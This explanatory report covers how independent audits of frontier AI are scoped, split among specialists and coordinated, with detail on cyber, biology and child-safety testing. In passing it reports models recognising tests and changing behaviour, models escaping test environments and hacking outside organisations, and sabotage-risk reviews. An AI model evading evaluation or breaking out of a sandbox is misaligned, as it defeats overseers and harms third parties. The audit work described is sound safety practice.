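# Coordinating independent audits of AI systems across specialist fields

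## What a multi-domain audit is and why it needs coordination

An AI audit is an independent check of a developer's claims about the safety and security of its systems. An outside organisation assesses those claims against criteria it set beforehand, using non-public information, and reaches a reasoned conclusion. A multi-domain audit covers several fields of risk, such as cybersecurity, biology and child safety. Hardly any organisation has experts in all of them, so several specialist auditors have to share the work, and someone has to coordinate it.

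*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could work. The proposal has more than forty authors and came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that wants independent audits of AI companies, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. Several of the authors work at organisations that test AI models, so they have first-hand experience of the practice and also a stake in its growth. They acknowledge that audits in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. There were only scattered outside tests, most of them done with no more access than an ordinary user has.

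The question became practical in 2026. After a run of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, six companies signed a White House document in September pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In December the White House announced that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outlets that covered the announcement include the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

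### Claims, criteria and evidence

Calder, a fictional developer, is a few weeks away from releasing a new model. It makes four claims about the model: it gives no serious help with cyberattacks, it gives no serious help with biological weapons, minors can use it safely, and thieves cannot steal it. The last claim mostly means that thieves cannot copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run the model themselves.

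An auditor can't check these claims without criteria that define "serious" and "safely". A criterion is a standard, fixed before the work starts, for what would count as good enough. For biology, the auditor might decide that the claim fails if volunteers with the model do markedly better at planning hazardous laboratory work than volunteers with a search engine. For theft, the criterion has to specify the kind of thief, since defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Criteria can come from laws, technical standards, industry practice or the company's own policies, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) has no accepted set with enough detail. For now, an auditor has to write some of the criteria as well as judge whether the company meets them.

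Evidence is anything that helps show whether a claim meets its criterion, such as test results, system logs, internal memos and interviews with staff. An evaluation is a test or study of what a system does or how well a safeguard works, and it produces one kind of evidence. Typically, researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, which causes confusion. If a biology laboratory puts five hundred questions to Calder's model and publishes the score, that is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the score with the criterion, considers it alongside the rest of the evidence, and draws a conclusion about the claim.

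Buck, of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, draws a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other well-known papers combine the two. He argues that they require different skills, and sees little benefit in having the people who try to break into a company's network work for the organisation that makes the overall judgement. If he is right, splitting an audit among several organisations would make sense even if one firm could hire every expert. The audit would then depend heavily on how findings are handed over, because whoever draws the conclusion is several steps away from whoever took the measurement.

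Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit should cover into four categories:

- Intentional misuse, where people use a system to do harm.
- Unintended system behaviour, where the system does something harmful that nobody wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- Information security, which covers theft of models and data and tampering with them.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or the facilitation of self-harm.

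Calder's claims fit this scheme unevenly. The cyber and biology claims belong under misuse and the theft claim under information security. The claim about minors falls under two categories, because emotional dependence is a social phenomenon and generating child sexual abuse material is misuse. Calder has claimed nothing about unintended behaviour, so an auditor who only verified claims would never examine it. This is a good reason for the proposal to insist that auditors also measure a company against laws, its own policies and industry best practice. Those standards don't cover every category equally. According to the same paper's comparison, company policies and the main American and European rules fully cover information security, but two leading state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, omit emergent social phenomena, which leaves an auditor examining the claim about minors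 with fewer standards to apply.

### The steps of an audit

The work begins with scoping. Calder and its auditors sign a contract that names the claims, the criteria, the systems to examine and anything they will leave out. Scoping mistakes are hard to repair later. Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, so an accurate audit of the public chatbot can miss a riskier version used internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find. They also recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can change the test to fit the outcome.

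An audit also depends on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and white-box access includes the weights and everything else inside. Calder's biology auditor will also want a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal hides what the model knows. The length of access matters as much as its depth. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment because of its limited access.

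Then the specialists gather evidence, mostly separately. The cyber team gives the model hacking tasks and tries to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. The child-safety team might hold long conversations with it while posing as a thirteen-year-old. The security team tries to break in, and someone interviews the staff who approve releases. All of them need to confirm that the model under test is the one Calder will release. They also need to keep their test questions from Calder, since a model trained on those questions will pass. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marker data in the test sets, which can later reveal whether a developer trained on them. A harder problem, which evaluators told NPR worries them, is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

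Analysis means comparing all this with the criteria, which takes more than adding up scores. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system may be able to do worse than anything the testers found. If the biology team found no serious help in four days, it could still have missed help that a patient attacker would find in four weeks.

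Calder reads the draft before it becomes final and may correct its facts. For example, it can point out that a tester used an outdated configuration, or supply a log that the auditors missed. It should not negotiate the verdict. An opinion piece in the Financial Express, *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, argues that correcting facts is not editorial control and that a dispute over wording should not bury a finding. This boundary is harder to apply in a meeting, where "you have misunderstood our safeguard" can be either a correction or pressure. Brundage and colleagues would limit the developer's comments to set points in the process, keep its replies on record, and send unresolved disputes to a procedure such as arbitration.

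The auditors then reach a conclusion on each claim and say how much confidence it deserves. A careful conclusion can be quite narrow. For example, the auditors might say that in three weeks of testing from outside, they found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They set out their conclusions and reasoning in a report. Calder's board and executives get the full report, and the public gets a shorter version.

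Follow-up starts as soon as the report is out, because the conclusion holds only for what the auditors examined. The report should state its validity conditions, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how users reach the model. If Calder loosens a filter a month later, or gives the model a web browser, a condition no longer holds and the conclusion should lapse until someone looks again. Brundage and colleagues check more often where things change faster: perhaps once or twice a year for a company's governance, after every release or serious incident, and continuously, through automated monitoring, for the model's day-to-day behaviour. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to trigger a new review.

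### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors may clear Calder in the same words, even if one spent three weeks testing it from outside and the other spent years with free access inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The higher the level, the less the auditor relies on unverified claims from the company.

| Level | Typical work and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor checks | What can still slip through |
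|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents; $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company states about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
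| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, interviews across departments; $1 million or more | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | A sample of the company's own tests, by repeating them; whether the tested model is the deployed one; whether staff follow policy | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
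| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Every material part of the company's safety argument; major training runs and decisions as they happen | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records; several million dollars a year | That long-studied cryptography holds | Whether the company is deceiving its auditors, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

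The costs are loose guesses, and the paper labels them as such. The order of magnitude still helps to explain the recommendations.

AAL-1 is the proposed baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. There were early examples by the end of 2025, including one in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Outsiders learn more from such an audit than from the company's own assurances, but they learn little about the company as a whole. Some other professions would not call this kind of review an audit.

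Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1 the auditor still relies heavily on the company's statements, whereas at AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathered directly, so it can catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of the year if someone first invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They do not ask every developer to meet it, because the extra confidence costs money and is worth most where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm.

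Of the two upper levels, AAL-3 looked very difficult at the least when the paper appeared, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to know they have seen everything important, and at Calder an employee could carry the weights out of the building on a USB stick. Ruling out hidden training runs would take continuous monitoring and a trustworthy account of how the company uses its computing power, and the tools for both were immature. As in arms control, the information that would settle an outsider's doubts is also often the information the company has the best reasons to keep secret. The paper gave possible readiness dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, assuming large investments starting soon.

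The scale suits a single examination better than a multi-domain audit, because Brundage and colleagues assign one level to each audit. Calder's security auditor may spend months with logs and interviews while the biology auditor gets a few days of black-box testing. A single "AAL-2" on the cover would then overstate how thoroughly the biology was examined. A separate level for each claim would be more accurate.

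### What goes wrong when nobody coordinates

Suppose that Calder hires four specialist auditors separately, and that all four are good at their jobs.

The teams' requests will overlap. The cyber and biology teams both need the version without safeguards, the cyber and security teams both want the logs, and every team wants an hour with the person who approves releases. Evaluators mostly work under separate confidential contracts, so Calder has to negotiate four times and its engineers may build four test environments. The terms can also vary widely. When OpenAI took on four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for dictating different terms to each, with very different amounts of time and access.

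A more dangerous problem is that risks can fall between two auditors. Suppose the biology auditor correctly concludes that the safeguards block dangerous answers, and the security auditor correctly concludes that a well-funded gang could steal the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the safeguards, so the biology result offers no reassurance against that thief, yet neither report mentions this. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a sound finding about one part as if it settled the question for the whole. They see a similar gap within security, between ordinary protection against theft and AI-specific threats such as poisoned training data, where each team may assume that the other is handling them. More diligence from each specialist would not close these gaps, because no specialist has done anything wrong.

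The auditors will also report their findings on different scales. Calder's chief executive might receive a "medium" for cyber, a percentage improvement over a search engine for biology, a count of failed conversations for child safety and two "critical" vulnerabilities in the network, and could not tell from the four reports which of these should delay the release. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors already differ so much in their scoring and in the threats they assume that comparing their results can be difficult or meaningless.

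Dividing an audit among specialists also leaves no one accountable for the whole. If somebody steals the model and uses it to plan a biological attack, the biology auditor can show that the safeguards worked, and the security auditor can show that it reported the vulnerability. Brundage and colleagues list this dilution of accountability among the challenges for any audit team that spans several organisations.

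There are four main views on who should coordinate a multi-domain audit. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the entire audit, from its scope to its conclusions. The developer could also do it, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it signed separate agreements with its four assessors and gave each its own task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators could instead coordinate among themselves by agreeing on minimum terms such as AEF-1 and holding every developer to them. Or a public or publicly backed body could set the standards, accredit the auditors and inspect their work, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. These approaches can be combined, and Brundage and colleagues want both a lead auditor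 on each audit and a public body overseeing all the audits.

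## How audits differ in cybersecurity, biology and child safety

An audit coordinator has to combine very different kinds of evidence. Calder's cyber auditor can let the model attack a simulated network and count how often it succeeds. The biology auditor can't stage a biological attack to see whether the model helps, so they have to measure a proxy. The child-safety auditor may commit a crime by testing whether the model will generate illegal images, because if the safeguard fails, the test leaves one on the auditor's computer.

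### Cybersecurity: what the model can attack

Calder claims that its model gives no serious help with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gathers evidence on this sort of claim in two ways. One is a suite of small tasks in which the model has to find a weakness in a self-contained system and exploit it to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

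No model could complete an expert-tier cybersecurity task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch reports 68.6% for the same model on expert tasks and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than four points, so GPT-5.5's lead of about three points is very weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

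Small tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion strings dozens of steps together across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to break into. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The results below run to May 2026 and include the later tests in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

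| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts (30%); 22 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts (60%) | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts (30%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts (30%); Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10 | Not finished |

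With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. The rise from three to six could also be luck, because two equally able versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's three completions of "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, are better evidence that something had changed. Both versions had the same product name, so an audit's validity conditions have to name the exact checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training).

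The results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the auditor allows. AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt on a cyber range, and performance was still rising at that limit. A patient attacker using more tokens might do better, so the figures are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do.

AISI deliberately allows far less, 2.5 million tokens per task, when it uses the small tasks to track progress over time. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length would double more than twice between annual audits.

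AISI acknowledges weaknesses in these estimates. Its staff timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under the token limit, so the suite could no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability. An auditor who reuses an old suite will have the same problem and may rate two models as equal when their abilities differ greatly.

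A bigger difference from real networks is that nobody defends the ranges. They have no security team and few of the tools a real company would use to detect intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. The model also starts with network access and instructions to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has been given access, but AISI cannot tell whether the model could beat good defences. It plans to add ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

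In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one way for a model to reach the "High" cyber level was to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Success on an undefended range, however often repeated, would not show whether a model can do that. The auditor would need to use a harder range or state that the evidence doesn't establish that the model meets the threshold.

The cyber team needs professional penetration testers and someone to keep the attack inside the test environment. It also needs engineers who can connect the model to tools and let it work through a long task, because a badly set-up model looks weaker than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that frontier models hacked outside organisations, including governments, during testing in 2026. ITPro reported in August that the British data regulator was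 watching the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and the United States has a similar federal law. Calder can let an auditor attack Calder's own machines, but it can't authorise an attack on a stranger's server that the model happens to find. Governments can also limit who may test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, but AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

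Success rates are usually safe to publish, but a working attack on software that people still use is not, at least until the maker has fixed it. Infosecurity Magazine described government hackathons that used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in British public-sector systems, which staff then patched. Publishing the list before the patches would have helped attackers exploit those flaws. The solutions to the cyber ranges also have to stay private so that nobody trains a model on them.

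### Cybersecurity: whether thieves can steal the model

None of this tests Calder's claim that thieves cannot steal the model. A model could be very bad at hacking and still have its weights on a server that anyone in the company can reach. A different team has to check how the weights are protected, even though both teams work in "cybersecurity" and may well come from the same firm.

In a cybersecurity audit, the evidence is mostly about people and systems inside Calder. The auditor finds out where copies of the weights are, who can reach them, and whether copying them would appear in the logs. With Calder's permission, testers may try to break in through the network or by persuading an employee to hand over a password. The audit needs network defenders and specialists in insider threats. If the criterion names a foreign intelligence service, the team may also need people with security clearances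 who know how such services work.

A number like "6 of 10" would be of little use to a reader here. Testers who fail to break in may have had less skill or time than the thief in the criterion, and a single success may be enough to disprove the claim. The public report has to leave out most of the detail, because a precise account of Calder's defences would help attackers. The auditor can tell the public what kind of attacker it considered and whether serious problems remain open, but Calder's board needs the specifics.

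The two kinds of result are still connected. Thieves can use models to attack networks, and as models get better at this, defences that were good enough last year may not be good enough now. Calder's own model could also be a threat, since models have already escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The security auditor should therefore ask whether the model under test could reach Calder's weights from its test environment, which either team might overlook if it worked alone.

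### Biology: from question sets to the laboratory

Calder also claims that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons. NTI (2026), a security nonprofit that runs a working group on biology evaluations with Concordia AI, separates what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. An evaluation might examine the bare model, the finished product, the safeguards, or people who use the model. Depending on its design, it can support a conclusion about ability, about safeguards, or about "uplift", meaning how much better people perform with the model's help. NTI adds that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. That risk also depends on who wants to do harm and what materials they can get, which model testing can't reveal.

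Question sets are the easiest kind of evidence to gather. An auditor gives the model hard questions that have known answers and compares its score with human experts' scores. On the sets AISI uses, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models have far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up in chemistry. AISI points out that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful as a trained scientist in the laboratory. It also tests whether models can write experimental plans and work out why an experiment went wrong.

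Expert red-teaming is somewhat closer to real use. Specialists hold long conversations with the model and judge whether its help would be accurate and useful to someone with bad intentions. They also try to get past the safeguards, which is a separate test. But experts are poor stand-ins for beginners, because they notice the model's mistakes and know what to ask next, so they can use answers that would leave a beginner stuck.

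Testing what novices can do requires putting them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

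The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials they needed. Almost all the study staff, including those who judged the samples, were unaware of which group a sample came from. The researchers registered the trial's design before the trial began, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

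The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group therefore succeeded about four-fifths as often (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are consistent with any effect from the models cutting success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

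The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped with tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they observed, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If Calder's criterion were "volunteers with the model are no more than twice as likely to succeed", this trial could not show whether Calder met it.

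Other measures suggested some benefit. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the low completion rates became clear, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a new analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

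The two intervals have the same upper end, but they estimate different things. The researchers chose the measure behind the 0.79 in advance and designed the analysis behind the 1.42 afterwards. The later analysis uses more of the data, but it also gave them more room to choose. An auditor should report both results and label which was planned in advance, because an executive would be too relaxed after seeing only "no significant difference" and would overestimate the strength of the evidence after seeing only "1.4 times".

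The chat records help explain why the models' high scores on question sets did not carry over to lab work. The models gave usable step-by-step help with some procedures but often got the details of DNA assembly wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

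The biggest problem for an audit is the age of the models. The AI group began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by the end of that year the models were well over a year old. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. Users could get more help from better models or with more practice.

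A trial that takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months of analysis will not fit before a release if auditors get as little time as SecureBio, which had four business days with Astra. An earlier trial can still help auditors interpret test scores. Its result gives little reassurance about Calder's new model if that model scores far above the trial's models on the same questions, and more if the scores are similar. In both cases the auditor is inferring from one model to another, and the report should state that inference explicitly.

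Even a large, current trial would need a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set the "High" level for biology at meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat. Hong and colleagues studied the right sort of people for that test, but they note that the field has no consensus on how much uplift counts as meaningful. Biologists can't determine that amount from the data alone, because somebody has to decide how much extra risk is tolerable.

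### Why biology test questions can be hazardous

Biology evaluations keep their questions secret to prevent cheating, as most exams do, but the more serious reason is that the questions and answers could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. A good question about why such a procedure fails may reveal the step where people usually fail, and the answer key explains how to get past it. A complete set, sorted by difficulty, would amount to a guide to the obstacles. Detailed results can also be dangerous, because they would show a reader which model to ask about which step.

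SecureBio's published working principles address both problems. It keeps one set of questions to itself and compares a model's score on that set with its score on the others. If the model does much better on the questions that other people have seen, those questions may have leaked into its training data. SecureBio also hides marker text in its tests, withholds the answers to its private questions from developers, and gives them only summary scores, so that nobody can train a model on particular items. Its contracts also forbid such training.

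The same principles limit what SecureBio tells the public. It withholds hazardous material, and decides what counts as hazardous using a fixed list of topics, advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both. Developers may flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it looks bad. When SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut affects the conclusion. This last rule is a good one for any field with secrets, because an unexplained gap in a report could hide either dangerous instructions or a result that embarrasses the developer.

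SecureBio asks developers for the version of a model closest to the public release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses the funding. It also publishes its own report or statement beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. These promises cover only SecureBio's own conduct, so they cannot make a developer grant enough access. When its access was too limited to judge something, SecureBio says so publicly.

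The biology team needs laboratory scientists who know the relevant field, biosecurity specialists who can recognise dangerous information, and statisticians if it runs trials. The law mostly regulates what they handle and whom they share information with. Hong and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board, and their volunteers worked in a laboratory built for moderate biological hazards. Advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security had to authorise publication.

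SecureBio lists export controls among the rules it follows. These can restrict technical information as well as goods, and under American rules, showing controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even within the same building. This complicates the field's efforts to agree on methods across borders. NTI's working group includes organisations from China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which can more easily share a way of interpreting results than the questions that produced them.

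### Child safety: when the test itself is illegal

Calder also claims that minors can use its model safely. The claim covers several largely unrelated dangers to children. The model might produce sexual images of children. It might help an adult groom a child, which means winning the child's trust in order to abuse them. It might give a teenager harmful answers about self-harm, or encourage a lonely child to depend on it instead of people.

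Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images creates a legal problem that cyber and biology auditors do not have. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it is already a crime in Britain to make, possess or distribute such images, including those made with AI. An auditor who asks an image model for one learns something useful if the model refuses. If it complies, the auditor has made an illegal image, so the test is at best lawful only when the model refuses.

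Developers face the same obstacle. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law prevents companies from testing whether their AI can produce such material, or puts them at serious legal risk if they try, so they cannot tell when a safeguard has failed. Calder may therefore have no test results of its own for an auditor to check.

Britain has started to build a way round this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise to test technology for this purpose. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says these could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them. Ministers could charge fees, attach conditions and make breaking those conditions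 a crime punishable by a fine.

But section 111 only gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any yet. Until they do, nobody can rely on the defence, including Calder's auditor.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool built or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had no start date in the official text of 25 August 2026. The government aims it at people who retrain ordinary models on abuse images, not at general AI developers. It still matters to auditors because they may want to examine such a tool to learn how offenders defeat a developer's safeguards. Section 111 would let ministers authorise that too.

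Written answers can be illegal as well. British law forbids possession of a "paedophile manual", an item containing advice on sexually abusing children, and the Act includes this among the offences that the testing defence could cover. An auditor who gets a chatbot to explain how to groom a child could therefore be breaking the law by saving the transcript. A text-only test is safer than an image test, but a lawyer should still review it before the test starts.

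American federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-made ones that a viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child. A British authorisation would be no defence in an American court, which matters if the auditor is in London and the developer's servers are in Virginia. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reported that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for legal protection for third-party evaluators in general.

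Without authorisation, an auditor has to rely on indirect evidence. It can check how the developer screens requests and whether staff act on reports of abuse. It can also ask how Calder cleaned its training data. The government's factsheet describes a scan that border officers use to compare the files on a device with a police database of known abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and downloads nothing. A similar check of training data would spare the auditor from viewing the images, but it would find only material the police already knew about. Even clean data would not prove that the model can't produce new abuse images.

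Figures from the Internet Watch Foundation show why it is hard to accept this indirect evidence as enough. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. These counts cover only what the foundation found online, and they do not show which company's model made a given video or how often Calder's safeguards fail.

### Child safety: grooming, self-harm and emotional dependence

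Researchers have made more progress on the dangers they can test in conversation. *CAREBench* (2026) leaves out explicit abuse material and tests how models respond to earlier signs of harm. Its 500 prompts cover 12 categories of risk, including adults who want help to manipulate or isolate a child, and children who are growing emotionally dependent on the AI. Parents and clinicians helped judge the responses. In a good response, the model recognises the danger and refuses, calms the situation or points the child towards other people. Seven frontier models failed between 2% and 58% of the time, and they failed in different categories, so Calder could do well overall and still be bad at recognising grooming.

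KORA, a project that tests how safe AI is for children, found worse results on average than *CAREBench*. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* that, among 32 models from nine providers, a typical model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The two projects test different situations and define failure differently, so their results don't contradict each other. A rate such as "fails 20% of the time" is therefore close to meaningless until the reader knows which test produced it. Neither project's failure rate has an agreed threshold separating safe from unsafe.

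KORA has also tested 11 finished apps, which are closer to what a child encounters. One AI system plays the child and talks to the app in its default settings, and another judges the conversation. Each app gets four conversations on each of 26 risks, or 104 in total. That is enough for a rough overall picture but provides very little evidence about any single risk. An app that passes all four conversations about self-harm could plausibly still fail about half the time.

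Using a simulated child avoids the ethical problem of exposing real children to a chatbot that might harm them. But the simulated child may not talk like a real one, and an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. Clinicians and child-protection specialists should check a sample of the conversations, and if they disagree with the AI judge, the failure rate needs correcting before it goes into an audit.

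Conversation length also matters in child safety audits, because a worried child is unlikely to stop after one message. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated longer exchanges with children and found that response quality fell by 6% to 24% between the first turn and the worst one. They also found that safety varied across languages and countries. A test that sends one English message and scores one reply would miss both problems.

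Tests for self-harm need particularly careful scenarios, because teenagers may ask for something that sounds harmless. In one scenario from apgard, a group that builds youth-safety tests on KORA's tool, a teenager wants to disguise an eating problem in an ordinary food diary. A model that only checks for alarming words could miss the problem. The group also planned to release a test in late 2026 that follows warning signs over time.

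Emotional dependence is even harder to audit because it develops over weeks or months, while an auditor usually has to work with conversations that last minutes. The auditor can check whether the model encourages a child to confide only in it, but can't observe whether a real child stops seeing friends. Calder's usage records might show who talks to the model every night until three in the morning, but they also contain children's private conversations, so data protection law and decency limit who should read them.

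The child-safety team therefore needs child psychologists, clinicians, child-protection specialists, lawyers and people who know how to test models. It can publish failure rates and broad descriptions of scenarios, but it should not publish the prompts that defeated a safeguard, because offenders already share guides. According to the government's factsheet, a 2023 guide about a mainstream image model circulated widely on hidden forums.

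### What the three fields can share

Governments and evaluators are already looking for shared audit practices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets some out for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. AEF-1 covers access and independence in a similar way. Such shared terms need exceptions, because a biology auditor wants a model without safeguards, but a child-safety auditor could face legal action for testing an image model without them.

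| Part of the audit | Can all three fields use one rule? | What the rule covers, or why it has to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of access | Mostly | Every auditor needs the version due for release, enough time, and the right to report that access was too limited. Access to a version without safeguards depends on what the law allows the auditor to produce. |
| Independence | Yes | Payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and control their own conclusions. |
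| Report form | Yes | Each report gives the claim, the criterion, the version tested, the number of attempts, the result, the uncertainty, and whether anything withheld affects the conclusion. |
| Methods | No | Cyber auditors use task suites and simulated networks. Biology auditors use private questions, expert red-teaming and laboratory trials. Child-safety auditors use simulated conversations and, for illegal images, mostly indirect evidence. |
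| Thresholds | No | A completed attack on a network, a rise in novices' success in a laboratory and a failed conversation with a child have no common unit. Each field has to define serious harm for itself. |
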